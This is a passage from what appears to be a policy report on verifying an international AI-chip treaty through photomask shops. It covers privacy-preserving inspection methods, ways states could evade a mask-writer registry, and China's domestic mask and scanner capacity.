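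Splitting a processor into small dies makes several of these clues less reliable. AMD's MI300X, another AI processor, has eight computing dies of about 115 mm² each, smaller than the phone chip above. They sit on four larger dies, which contain the memory interfaces. An inspector who saw only the computing dies' masks would find small dies with no high-bandwidth memory interface. The masks for the larger dies would show the interface but not the main arithmetic blocks, and they could come from a different shop. Inspectors would need to know which dies the manufacturer later joins in one package, and a mask shop may not know that.

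Chipmakers also put different designs on one mask, usually to share the cost of making a few test chips. A secret die could sit beside several harmless ones, and the fab could cover those and print only the secret die. This is little use for hiding a large die like the 910C's, which leaves a strip less than 5 mm wide on one side of the printable area. It would work much better for a die the size of AMD's, so inspectors would have to examine every design on a mixed mask rather than only the largest.

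### Why chipmakers would object

Toppan's *Design Houses* tells chip designers that their designs are central to their business and closely guarded. This is advertising, but the memory makers that long hesitated to send sensitive masks to outside mask shops evidently felt the same way. Treaty inspectors would worry chip companies more than a supplier under contract would, because some inspectors might work for a rival government.

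A corrected mask file can expose secrets of both the chip designer and the fab. It contains the designer's layout, and the corrections reveal something about the fab's scanners and resists. Some of the layout's secrecy is temporary, because a competitor can buy the chip after launch, open it and photograph the layers. The corrections are harder to recover from a finished chip because they offset distortions in printing, which leaves the intended pattern on the chip rather than the corrected one.

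Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments in *Verification for International AI Governance*. States believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure, which the paper calls the transparency-security tradeoff. A shop that also makes masks for military chips would be an extreme case. Inspectors might have to accept that they cannot see those masks, and a violator could then hide masks for AI chips by labeling them as military.

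### Counts and coarse images

The least intrusive option is to give inspectors numbers but no layouts. They could see how many masks a shop wrote, how many were critical, how long each took to write and how large the dies were. That would let them notice missing writer hours or a new set of masks with a very large die. They could not tell an AI processor from a gaming one from these numbers, and they would still learn when a company was preparing a new product.

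Inspectors could learn quite a lot more from a deliberately blurred image of the mask. At 10 micrometers per pixel, the full patterned area fits in a 137-megapixel picture. A block 1 mm wide on the chip is 4 mm wide on the mask and would span 400 pixels, while the finest line on an immersion mask is about a sixtieth of a pixel wide. Inspectors should be able to make out dies and large repeated blocks but not individual circuits. Someone would need to test this on real masks, since two blocks with similar density might look the same. The treaty body would have to own or seal the camera, because otherwise the shop could substitute an image.

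### Sealed logs

Inspectors could also make it harder for a shop to rewrite its records later. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* proposes a method for finished chips that would also work for masks. Software reduces each record to a short code called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the record. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. The company publishes that final hash and keeps the records private.

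If inspectors later ask about one mask out of 700, the shop shows them that mask's record and the roughly ten hashes that connect it to the published hash. Inspectors can then confirm that nobody has changed the record since publication, without learning anything about the other 699 masks. The method costs almost nothing. Cankaya points out that Certificate Transparency, a system that logs the certificates websites use to identify themselves, has used it for more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

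Cankaya argues that this would protect the record against tampering, even by states, but the protection covers only entries already in the log. A government that controls a mask shop could still have it enter false records from the start or leave masks out. Certificate Transparency deals with omissions because Google's Chrome browser now requires certificates to be logged. Unlogged masks print as well as any others, so inspectors would have to do the equivalent by checking that every mask in a registered fab is in a log, which would miss masks used in undeclared fabs.

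### Fingerprints and an approved list

With a list of approved designs, inspectors could check a file without seeing its contents. Designers would submit a fingerprint of each approved chip, and inspectors would compute the fingerprint of the file at the mask shop and see whether it matches. An ordinary file hash would not work, because it can change when the design has not. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault (2018) explain in *Layout Database File Control* that opening and re-saving a common type of layout file changes its hash, because the file contains its creation date. Software can also describe the same shape in different ways.

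Their solution is to hash the geometry. The software merges overlapping shapes, describes each outline by a fixed set of rules, divides every layer into windows, and computes a separate hash for each window. The resulting small file shows which parts of which layers have changed but not what is in them. The two engineers work for XYALIS, which sells layout software. A patent covers the method, but they want it to become an open standard.

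The method has a few weaknesses for use in a treaty. The fab's corrections move the edges of shapes, so the fingerprint of the designer's layout would not match that of the corrected pattern. Designers or fabs would have to submit fingerprints of the corrected pattern, and new ones whenever the correction changed. The tiny conversion differences that Liu and colleagues describe would also prevent a match. Anyone might be able to guess a simple or standard pattern in a window by hashing likely patterns and looking for a matching fingerprint.

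A list of approved designs would still be far more useful than a list of banned ones. A violator could get a banned design past the check by moving one shape in each window. With an approved list, the altered design would fail to match, and inspectors could ask for an explanation. Barnett and colleagues suggest inspecting fabs to verify that they make only authorized designs, which would require such a list anyway. However, someone has to review each design before approving it, and small revisions are common. The windows would let reviewers concentrate on the parts that changed.

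The fingerprint describes a file, so inspectors would still have to confirm that the mask matches that file. They could also check finished chips. *Verification of Physical Chip Layouts Using GDSII Design Data* presents an algorithm that compares a layout with the one recovered by taking a chip apart. Speakers in SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* discuss using digital signatures and hashes to link design files, manufacturing records and finished chips. In each case, inspectors compare two versions of the same design, which is much easier than working out what an unknown layout does.

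### Neutral reviewers

Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral third-party authorities and privacy-protecting data sharing to address the industry's secrecy. In a mask shop, a small group of reviewers could examine the full layout and report only whether the chip falls under the treaty. Software on a sealed computer could also check the layout and output only a yes or no. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that rival states verify together and use for confidential computations. They designed it for checking AI work, but it could probably run layout checks too.

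Neutral reviewers would be attractive targets for spies because they would see unreleased chips from every company. The software would avoid that problem but would need to resist designs made to fool it. Nobody seems to have built such a system for masks.

The Oxford study's other main recommendation is to check more critical chips more closely, which suits mask shops well. Counts, blurred images and a sealed log could cover all masks. Reviewers would see the full layout only if the mask set was for an advanced process and had a large die, many repeated blocks or a connection to other dies in the same package. Most masks would not need this review. But unlike a chipmaker guarding against tampering, a treaty inspector has to assume that the chip's owner may be cheating. Signatures and custody records are much weaker evidence when the designer, the mask shop and the fab all answer to the same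 government.

### Trusted mask suppliers for US defense

The United States has audited mask shops for about two decades. A defense chip strategy of October 2003 made trust a minimum requirement, and the accreditation plan that followed covered masks as well as design, wafers, packaging and testing, according to the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA)'s *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program*. DMEA still runs the scheme, and its current terms, in *Trusted Supplier Program*, require suppliers to provide an assured chain of custody, prevent tampering, protect chips from reverse engineering and guard against interruptions in supply. In the systems the policy covers, defense programs must use accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for a specific military use.

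NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), slides from a group of accredited companies, lists what accreditation involves: security-cleared sites and staff, custody plans and documents, process controls, and internal and external audits. DoD's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets defense agencies rely on test results and other evidence, or on approved risk-based methods, instead of accreditation where appropriate.

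The program shows that a commercial mask shop can work under outside audits and document who handled each mask. However, only two accredited sites made masks in October 2017, a GlobalFoundries plant in Vermont and a Photronics plant in Texas. Many accredited suppliers also run an ordinary commercial process, and customers have to ask for the trusted one. Accreditation therefore covers only particular orders, but a treaty inspector would need to know about everything else the shop made.

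The incentives also differ. An accredited shop wants the government's business, and the government wants its own chips to be safe, so both gain from accurate records. The secrecy rules would also make treaty inspections harder, because a shop that admits only cleared staff to its defense work could not easily admit foreign inspectors.

### Registering "mask works"

The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 created a register of "mask works", meaning the layouts of a chip's layers rather than the physical plates. The purpose of registration is to stop competitors from copying a layout. For a chip already on the market, the U.S. Copyright Office's *§ 211.5 Deposit of identifying material* requires applicants to deposit four examples and a picture of every layer, magnified at least 20 times and enough to reveal the basic circuitry. The government keeps the material for as long as the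 protection lasts.

Applicants can hold back trade secrets. For a chip on the market, they may withhold up to two layers in every five. In place of those layers, they submit either a microform printout of the design data or a partly blacked-out picture with more visible than hidden. If the chip is not yet on the market and the new layout makes up at least a fifth of it, they may withhold any layer on similar terms. The Copyright Office can also relax the rules in individual cases.

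The law shows that a government office can collect layouts layer by layer while letting companies keep some layers secret. But registration is voluntary, and a company can apply up to two years after a chip first goes on sale, which is too late for a treaty that aims to stop production. The deposit rules don't require anyone to compare the pictures with the masks. A violator could also withhold the layers that show the arithmetic blocks.

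## Could chips be made without a registered mask writer?

Yes. A state with a stock of old masks could keep making AI chips for years, possibly by the million, without using a mask writer at all. The other routes look much weaker today. The fastest laboratory electron-beam machines could write a set of critical masks in a few months, but the masks would probably align badly. Nobody is known to have made an advanced processor with nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. Direct writing, which draws the pattern on every wafer separately, would produce a few hundred chips per machine each year. (A state might also build its own writers or buy an old one.)

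### Thousands of chips or millions

A violator who wants only a few thousand AI chips may not need to make any. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Until a treaty body has located most of these chips, buying or diverting a few thousand would be much easier than running a secret production line.

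A few thousand chips would also be hard to find once they were running. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), but a small cluster can run the finished model. Small-scale production would therefore matter most in a treaty's later years, when existing chips are under control and developers need less computing power for the same result.

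The earlier estimates for a chip like Huawei's Ascend 910C imply 6 to 13 packaged chips per wafer. Ten thousand chips therefore take about 800 to 1,600 wafers, and a million take about 80,000 to 160,000.

### Masks from before the treaty

A mask made before the treaty prints just as well after it. A standard glass plate weighs about a third of a kilogram, so a full set of 80 weighs around 26 kg without its boxes and would fit in a car. Stored masks need no power or service contract.

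One mask set would easily be enough for 10,000 chips. A million chips would take two or three sets at the replacement rate assumed earlier, which implies that each mask prints about 60,000 wafers. If masks wore out after only 7,000 wafers, a million chips would take 12 to 23 sets.

Even the larger stockpile would be affordable. At Kasprowicz's price of $165,000 per immersion mask, ten sets of 30 critical masks would cost about $50 million, less than one immersion scanner. One writer could make them in about seven months, and a large mask shop could spread the work over several machines without disrupting its other orders. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile computing hardware before it takes effect, and any state that expected to keep a fab running could cheaply add masks to that stockpile.

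A stockpile of masks has two serious weaknesses. The masks fix the chip design, so the program can't correct a mistake or move to a better chip. The corrections in the patterns are also matched to one fab, so masks stolen from TSMC would probably print poorly on a secret line in another country. The most likely stockpiler is therefore a government whose own chipmakers already produce AI chips and could supply both the masks and the process.

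A frozen chip design would lose value more slowly if the computing power needed for a given AI capability kept falling, because a violator could do more each year with the same chip. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, though restrictions on research might slow that decline.

### Masks diverted after the treaty starts

A declared fab could also lend its masks to a hidden line. In the earlier example, a line starting 10,000 wafers a month keeps each mask in a scanner for only 3.3 days a month. A courier could take the mask to a second site and bring it back before the fab needed it again. Spare copies and masks for discontinued chips would be even easier to divert, because the fab would not be using them.

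Inspectors would not catch this by reading the number on the mask, because a registered shop made the mask. They would also need to know where the mask is supposed to be and whether anyone is still allowed to use it.

### A declared inventory of masks

An inventory would provide that information. When the treaty started, each state would declare its existing masks for advanced chips, listing a number, design, owner and location for each. Mask shops would add new masks, fabs would report every transfer, and inspectors would watch the destruction of masks no longer in use. Finding a mask in a scanner that was missing from the inventory, or listed as destroyed, would be evidence of a violation.

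Proposals for chips already include the basic methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest that firms document the transfer and storage of components along the AI chip supply chain, and their plan for fab inspections includes inventory audits. Inspectors could use seals on masks in storage. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 seals in place to keep material and equipment contained.

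The number of masks would make it hard to seal each one. The 11 companies in the 2019 eBeam Initiative survey wrote about 180,000 masks a year on variable-shaped-beam writers alone. If fabs keep such masks for five years, which is only an assumption, about 900,000 exist. Inspectors could seal cabinets instead, which would take about 9,000 seals at 100 masks per cabinet. But masks in regular use move constantly between scanners, storage, cleaning and inspection, so their cabinets could not stay sealed for long.

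A narrower inventory, covering only critical masks for large dies made with advanced processes, would be more practical. If there were 200 such designs, each with two copies of 30 critical masks, the inventory would cover 12,000 masks. Deciding which designs to include would be difficult, since a processor made of several small dies might not qualify.

The worst problem is that a government could leave a mask set out of its starting declaration, and inspectors would have no easy way to discover it. They could compare the declared inventory with the mask shops' old job logs. The number of masks written, minus those rejected or destroyed, should equal the number that remain. This works only if the logs are accurate and complete. Mask shops could make that more likely by publishing hashes of their logs now, as Cankaya proposes for chips, so that nobody could rewrite them undetected when negotiations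 began.

I would therefore treat an inventory as a way to make diversion riskier, and not as proof that no stockpile exists.

### Laboratory electron-beam machines

Universities and research centers use electron-beam machines that draw with one finely focused beam. JEOL's *JBX-A9 Series Electron Beam Lithography System* lists a maximum current of 400 nanoamperes (nA, billionths of an ampere), and *New EBPG Plus*, from JEOL's German competitor Raith, lists 350 nA. IMS's multi-beam MBMW-101 has 1,000 nA. By current alone, the JEOL machine could deliver the dose for the full-size mask in the earlier example in 9.5 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for the MBMW-101.

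The JEOL machine could not use all that current on a fine pattern, because a single beam has to visit every point in turn. That sets a second minimum:

single-beam write time ≥ A / (s² × f)

A is the area of the pattern, s is the distance between neighboring points, and f is the number of points the machine can expose per second, which is at most 200 million for the JEOL machine. With points 20 nm apart, a 137 cm² pattern has 34 trillion points and takes 48 hours to expose at that maximum rate. Delivering a dose of 100 µC/cm² in that time requires a beam current of only 80 nA.

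The machine can skip blank areas, so a half-filled pattern would take about 24 hours. Wider spacing between points would save time but make the edges rougher. Stage movements and recalibration would add time. Two days is a reasonable estimate for a dense critical layer. An older Raith machine, described on TU Delft's *Raith EBPG-5200* page, exposes at most 125 million points per second and would take 76 hours.

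Elmar Platzgummer of IMS argued in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Mask Writing Finally Comes Of Age* that a write of around 60 hours is no longer practical, because the resist ages and the machine becomes unstable, and suggested a limit of two days. Platzgummer was selling a faster machine, but Raith's specifications support the point about stability. They allow the beam to drift by up to 20 nm an hour, which could add up to almost a micrometer over two days, so the operator would have to correct the position against a reference mark every few minutes.

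Speed alone does not rule out this route. If half the masks pass, a set of 30 takes 60 attempts, or 2,880 hours at two days each. One machine running 80% of the time could finish two sets a year, as many as the production line in the earlier example needed.

Placement accuracy is a bigger obstacle. JEOL lists errors of up to 9 nm in joining neighboring fields and in aligning one layer with another. The scanner shrinks a 9 nm error on the mask to 2.3 nm on the wafer. If two masks pattern the same layer and their errors are independent, the combined error is about 3.2 nm, or 16% of a 20 nm gap, not counting the scanner's own error. The combined error for the Delft machine, which has errors of up to 20 nm on the mask, is about 7 nm, or roughly a third of the gap. The best mask writers are accurate to about 1 nm on the mask.

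These figures are probably optimistic for a mask. Laboratory machines usually align a new layer to marks already on the wafer. A blank plate has none, so the machine would have to rely on its own measurements across more than 100 mm.

The program would also have to find and repair defects, which requires equipment that few laboratories own.

A laboratory machine might therefore support a program that needs thousands of chips and tolerates a very low yield, but it is poorly suited to making millions. It would be more useful for replacing a broken mask in an old set, or for making masks for 28 nm chips, which need less accurate alignment.

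A sensible registry rule would cover only laboratory machines that can hold a standard 6-inch mask, expose more than about 100 million points per second and place features to within 10 nm. The mask size requirement should apply to the stage rather than the plate holder. The Delft machine is listed only for 4-inch and 5-inch mask plates, but it can write an area 200 mm square, so it might need only a new holder to take a 6-inch plate.

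### Writing directly on wafers

Direct writing needs neither a mask nor a scanner, so it would get around both kinds of registry. de Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, notes that electron-beam lithography has existed since the 1970s and has always been limited by its speed rather than its resolution.

The formula for multi-beam mask writing gives a minimum of 19.6 hours to write one layer on a 300 mm wafer (707 cm²), at a dose of 100 µC/cm² and a beam current of 1 microampere. If the machine writes the 12 critical layers of a 7 nm chip and ordinary scanners print the rest, each wafer takes 236 hours, or almost ten days. A machine running 80% of the time would finish about 30 wafers a year, enough for 190 to 380 chips. Making 10,000 chips in a year would take 26 to 53 machines, and making a million would take thousands.

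Even this estimate is generous, because a feature on the wafer has one-sixteenth of the area it has on a mask and so receives one-sixteenth as many electrons at the same dose. Restoring the number of electrons would take 16 times the dose and 16 times as long. A multi-beam mask writer would also need a different stage, because it is built to hold mask blanks, not wafers. A single-beam laboratory machine would be far too slow. With points 5 nm apart, the JEOL model would need more than five months to cover one layer of one wafer.

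Commercial direct writers are much faster, but they draw coarser patterns. Multibeam's *Our Products* gives a typical speed of one to two wafers per hour per chamber, with up to three chambers per system. Its higher figure of 25 wafers per hour applies only to writing identification codes on chips. The machine uses low-energy electrons, which expose the resist more efficiently. LaPedus reports in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that it can have about 18 columns writing at once. For comparison, Canon's newest 248 nm scanner prints 400 wafers per hour, according to 辛 (2026) in *佳能发售KrF半导体光刻机“FPA-6400ES6a” 实现高生产率和业界高水平套刻精度*.

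Multibeam's machine can write features as small as 30 nm wide when isolated and 50 nm when packed together. A single immersion exposure can print smaller features, so the machine can't write the critical layers of a 7 nm chip. LaPedus writes that it is not really meant for leading-edge logic. Its intended uses include packaging, photonics and quantum devices. A Taiwanese university is due to receive one in 2027. *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System* (Emanuel, Choi et al.) presents another such machine, from the American company SecureFoundry, for prototypes and low-volume production.

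A version with finer resolution would be worth monitoring. If a three-chamber system could write 20 nm features, with the dose raised to keep the number of electrons per feature constant, it would be about six times slower than Multibeam's best typical speed. It could still write the 12 critical layers on about 560 wafers a year, enough for 3,600 to 7,200 chips. No such machine appears to be on sale, but a treaty could cover it in advance by defining electron-beam equipment by speed and resolution, whether it writes on masks or wafers.

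Direct writing with light is no substitute. The digital lithography system that Nikon announced in October 2026 is aimed at lines 500 nm wide.

### Nanoimprint

A nanoimprint lithography machine spreads liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned plate called a template into it, hardens the resist and lifts the template away. Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* page lists a minimum line width of 14 nm for its nanoimprint machine, finer than a single immersion exposure can print. A fab with this machine could in principle make advanced chips without EUV or immersion scanners.

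Nanoimprint lithography would still need an electron-beam writer. A mask shop writes a master template and usually stamps copies from it, and the fab presses the copies into the resist on its wafers. DNP (2025) announced a template with 10 nm lines, made by writing a coarser pattern on an electron-beam mask writer and then doubling the lines with deposited film. A registry of mask writers would therefore cover the master but not the copies, and one undeclared master could supply many templates.

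Inspectors could easily recognize a nanoimprint master by the size of its pattern. Nanoimprint does not shrink the pattern, so a full exposure field covers 26 by 33 mm of the plate, instead of 104 by 132 mm on a conventional photomask. Laboratory machines are also less suitable for writing masters for the same reason, because a 9 nm placement error on the template stays 9 nm on the wafer.

By 2026, nanoimprint had customers but no proven role in making processors. Canon shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a chip consortium, in September 2024 (Canon, 2024). FACTA's *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン／秘策は先端半導体装置「NIL」／開発に足掛け10年* (2026) still described the technology as the test of Canon's future growth. DNP has begun evaluating its templates and aims to start mass production in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, Canon presents nanoimprint as a complement to EUV for certain layers, not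 a replacement.

China has its own nanoimprint suppliers. Prinano, a company in Hangzhou, says it has validated mass production of photonic chips on 8-inch wafers at a tenth of the usual cost (Liu 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*). Photonic chips guide light and are much simpler to pattern than processors. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), nanoimprint currently suits products with few aligned layers, mostly under ten, and its use for advanced logic is still exploratory.

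One reason is alignment error, which Canon specifies as 4 nm or less. That is about the same as for its new 248 nm scanner, which prints much coarser layers. Huxiu gives 1.8 nm for the Canon machine, but Canon's own specification is the safer figure. Another reason is that contact wears the template and leaves residue on it, and manufacturers can't yet predict how long a template will last.

If engineers solved these problems, nanoimprint could matter much more than direct writing. At an assumed 10 wafers per hour, one machine could stamp 12 critical layers on about 5,800 wafers a year. With the same yields as before, those wafers would provide 37,000 to 75,000 chips, and a few dozen machines could make millions of chips a year.

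### Ranking the routes

The table lists the routes by likely output today, with the most productive first.

| Route | Likely output | Main limit | What would reveal it | Would a scanner registry miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old or diverted masks | thousands to millions of chips | scanners and a frozen design | mask numbers checked at scanners, wafer samples, gaps in the inventory | only in a declared fab, if the registry records locations but not use |
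| Masks from laboratory machines | thousands, at low yield | alignment and defects | a research machine running day and night, purchases of 6-inch mask blanks | same as for old masks |
| Direct writing | hundreds per machine each year | speed | many electron-beam machines at one site | yes |
| Nanoimprint | none proven for AI chips, but potentially tens of thousands per machine each year | alignment, defects and template wear | suppliers' sales records, orders for templates | yes |

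Old masks deserve the most attention because they are the only option that could be used to make millions of chips with existing technology. Making a million chips a year with them would still take three to six immersion scanners at the rate estimated earlier, so a registry that monitored how fabs use their scanners would have a good chance of exposing the program.

A registry of EUV and immersion scanners would miss direct writing and nanoimprint, which replace those scanners on the critical layers. Unregistered dry scanners could print the other layers. The simplest remedy is to register nanoimprint machines and fast direct writers too. Few companies make either kind, and most of the machines are new enough for their makers to know where they are. A treaty body would probably have time to add other technologies later, since Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken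 decades to mature.

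## Could China make masks for AI chips without foreign suppliers?

China could probably make masks for 7 nm chips without foreign suppliers, as long as the foreign mask writers already in the country keep running. SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since 2022 and appears to make its most advanced masks itself. But there is no public sign of a Chinese electron-beam mask writer in production, so China would have trouble replacing its foreign machines or adding many more. China is further along with scanners. A Chinese company delivered its first five immersion scanners in 2026, though they are still going through tests for 28 nm chips.

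China is the best real-world test of a mask registry because its chip industry is the largest that export controls have partly cut off from foreign tools. Its companies have the money and the motive to replace the machines a registry would track.

### SMIC's own mask shop

Most public information about Chinese mask making comes from merchant mask makers raising money on the Shanghai stock exchange. One is Guanshi Technology, a maker of display parts that started building a mask shop in Ningbo in 2023. In its answers to the exchange's questions, Guanshi (冠石科技, 2026) wrote that SMIC, like TSMC, Samsung and Intel, makes most of its masks for processes finer than 28 nm in-house. SMIC has recently begun to buy masks for older processes from merchants.

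If that is right, SMIC's shop must own electron-beam writers accurate enough for 7 nm multi-patterning. There seem to be no public figures on how many it has or who made them, but it would not need many. If SMIC starts 20 new 7 nm designs a year (a guess) and makes two copies of each critical mask, the earlier estimate of 400 writer hours per set gives 16,000 hours a year, enough to occupy two or three writers.

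Company filings are a poor guide to mask making in China. One 冠石科技 filing describes 28 nm as China's advanced manufacturing process, although SMIC had by then been selling 7 nm chips for about four years. Merchant mask makers write openly about their own plans but say very little about SMIC's most sensitive work.

### Domestic merchants

Independent Chinese mask shops are well behind SMIC. Guanshi cites industry figures that give domestic suppliers about 10% of China's market for chip masks and only 3% for high-end ones. The 3% probably excludes captive shops, because counting SMIC's own masks would raise it. Independent shops seeking investment in new lines also have a reason to emphasize how much of the market foreign rivals still hold.

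The table shows the status of five merchant mask makers in spring 2026. It draws on Guanshi's answers, similar answers from the Shenzhen mask maker Longtu Photomask (龙图光罩, 2026), and *掩膜版* (刘, 2026), an analyst's report from Dongguan Securities.

| Company | Finest masks it supplies | In testing or development | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxin | full sets at 90 nm, single masks at 40 and 28 nm | full sets at 40 nm | a 28 to 14 nm line, starting in 2026 |
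| Guanshi | some products at 65 nm | 55 and 40 nm | 28 nm |
| Longtu | 90 nm | 65 nm | a 40 to 28 nm line |
| Disi | 90 nm | 55 and 40 nm | not announced |
| Qingyi | 150 nm, in small volumes | 130 to 65 nm | 28 nm in 2027 or 2028 |

Luxin is the most advanced of the five, but its customers have approved only individual masks at 40 and 28 nm. Those approvals are little evidence of whether a full set would align well enough for a 7 nm chip.

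More companies are entering the business. New Ray Mask, a Guangzhou company chaired by former SMIC chief executive Tzu-yin Chiu, has begun preparing to list its shares, according to DIGITIMES's *Former SMIC CEO targets China photomask IPO after 12-inch wafer bet* (2026). Construction began in October 2025 on a mask project partly owned by the chipmaker Nexchip, with a planned investment of 12 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion). Longtu expects its new line to cost 1.95 billion yuan, according to its share prospectus (龙图光罩, *募集说明书*).

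Guanshi's progress shows how fast a newcomer can set up a mask shop with imported machines. It broke ground in October 2023, received its first electron-beam writer in July 2024, and had a complete 40 nm line running by March 2025, 17 months after breaking ground. At the end of 2025 the mask business employed 125 people. One of its vice-presidents had more than 35 years of experience, including at TSMC and SMIC, and had helped set up five mask shops.

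A secret shop with equally experienced staff might be ready about as quickly, although 7 nm masks would take longer to master than 40 nm ones. Commercial shops also have to wait for customers to approve their masks. Longtu says approval usually takes 18 to 24 months or more for 40 to 28 nm masks, and Guanshi had sold only about 22 million yuan ($3 million) of masks by the end of February 2026. A state that owned both the mask shop and the fab could skip much of the approval process and accept more failures.

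### Foreign-owned merchants and the 2024 shortage

Foreign-owned merchant mask shops supply much of China's demand for masks that are coarser than those SMIC makes itself but finer than those from domestic shops. Longtu says that Chinese fabs have long relied on these foreign-owned suppliers for 28 to 40 nm masks. Photronics and DNP set up a joint plant in Xiamen, Tekscend has a plant in Shanghai, and all three companies can also ship masks from abroad. According to Guanshi, the three companies made 84% of the world's merchant sales of chip masks in 2023.

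Chinese demand stretched these suppliers around 2024. Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming?* reported that all three were working at full capacity and still could not keep up, so some customers paid extra for rushed orders. The number of Chinese companies that design chips but do not manufacture them had grown to 3,243. SMIC's second 7 nm process, which relies on multi-patterning, also added to demand. (For comparison, Nvidia puts the number of masks for its H100 processor at 89.)

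The shortage is weak evidence that foreign shops were making SMIC's critical 7 nm masks. A 7 nm design also needs dozens of coarser masks, and SMIC could have ordered those from merchant mask shops while it wrote the critical ones itself.

The shortage has since eased for coarse masks. Longtu describes growing competition among Chinese suppliers at 130 nm and above, and 刘 reports that Longtu cut prices for some customers. Partly as a result, its profit fell by 39% in 2025, while its revenue barely changed. At 40 to 28 nm, Chinese mask shops have only begun to replace foreign ones. Worldwide, capacity for advanced masks was still tight in November 2026, when Tekscend linked the shortage to AI demand.

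China is likely to need many more masks in the 40 to 28 nm range. Longtu lists 19 existing or planned fabs for 12-inch wafers, most of them aimed at that range. These fabs will order masks from the new lines in the table and print with immersion scanners. Nearly all of this work will be unrelated to AI chips, so inspectors would have much more legitimate activity to sort through.

### Foreign writers in Chinese hands

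Chinese merchant mask shops buy their electron-beam writers abroad. Longtu told the exchange that only JEOL, NuFlare and a few other companies can make them. Guanshi bought its main equipment from the United States, Japan and Europe and has received two electron-beam writers, but it did not name their makers. Both machines are probably Japanese, since JEOL and NuFlare supply nearly all new variable-shaped-beam (VSB) machines.

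Guanshi calls the mask writer it received in December 2025 a 28 nm machine, but it might still be able to write 7 nm masks. NuFlare's EBM-8000P, for example, is sold for older chips but could probably write 7 nm masks slowly. To determine whether a writer can make 7 nm masks, a registry would need its model and measured accuracy. As more merchant mask shops move to 28 nm, the registry would need this information from more sites.

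Longtu says a mask writer takes 12 to 18 months to arrive after it is ordered, with 30% to 50% of the price due in advance, and that installation and tuning bring the total to more than two years. A treaty could require vendors to report orders as well as deliveries, so that inspectors would know about each new foreign writer at least a year before it arrived.

Longtu reported that the mask writers at its Zhuhai plant, which opened in March 2025, worked 6,077 of 18,469 available hours that year, or 33%. It disclosed the figure because the stock exchange had asked about its use of existing capacity, so total writer hours may be much less sensitive than layouts. In the same document, Longtu left blank the prices and technical requirements of the machines for its new line.

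There seems to be no public announcement of a multi-beam writer in a Chinese mask shop. But most of these machines belong to captive shops, which rarely announce them, and a Chinese buyer would have had time to get one. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* pointed out in early 2023 that mask-making tools faced no restrictions at all. IMS and NuFlare could disclose their delivery records to show whether China has any. Until then, the safest assumption for a treaty is that China has VSB writers good enough for 7 nm and may have a few multi-beam ones.

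### Chinese-built writers

The best-known Chinese electron-beam machine is Xizhi, unveiled in Hangzhou in August 2025. It draws directly on wafers and is meant to make quantum chips and help develop new semiconductors, according to EHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025). Export controls had kept the University of Science and Technology of China and Zhejiang Lab from buying similar machines. TrendForce reported that Xizhi had passed application tests and that several research institutions were discussing purchases.

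TrendForce reports that Xizhi can write lines 8 nm wide, far finer than the roughly 160 nm lines on an immersion mask, so resolution would not stop it from writing masks. The stated precision of 0.6 nm is harder to interpret. If it meant placement error across a whole mask, Xizhi would be more accurate than NuFlare's latest machine, which has an error of 1.1 nm. That is unlikely for a first product, and the figure more likely describes how finely Xizhi can steer its beam over a small area.

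Speed is the other problem. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that advanced chipmaking needs high throughput as well as precision. Speed matters less for writing masks than for writing patterns directly onto wafers, but Xizhi would probably have the same alignment problems as other laboratory machines.

Chinese companies sell laser writers for coarse masks. Xizhi shows that Chinese engineers can also build a working electron-beam column, the part that forms and steers the beam. They would still need a very accurate stage, faster electronics and years of calibration to turn it into a production mask writer for critical layers.

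### Immersion scanners in China

China has far more immersion scanners than it needs for AI chips. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years of work in lithography, puts the number in operation at about 350. AEI refers to "several hundred". The two figures are consistent, but neither source explains how it reached its own. A total of 350 would be about a fifth of the world's immersion scanners.

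AEI estimates that Chinese buyers took 70%, or about 90, of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2024. If China's fleet totals 350, it acquired about a quarter of those machines in that one year.

Huawei's goal for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, according to AEI. Making them would take 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a year at the earlier estimate of 16 to 32 working dies per wafer. Two to four immersion scanners, around 1% of the fleet, could process that many wafers at the scanner output estimated earlier. Even SMIC's whole forecast capacity at 7 nm and below in 2027 would need only about a tenth of the fleet.

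A list of scanner locations would reveal very little in China, where a large 28 nm fab could divert the few scanners needed for AI chips without moving them.

SMIC could also make chips more advanced than 7 nm with the same scanners. AEI reports that SMIC is developing a 5 nm process that costs an estimated 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. The process would make each chip expensive and require SMIC to write more masks.

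### Chinese-built scanners

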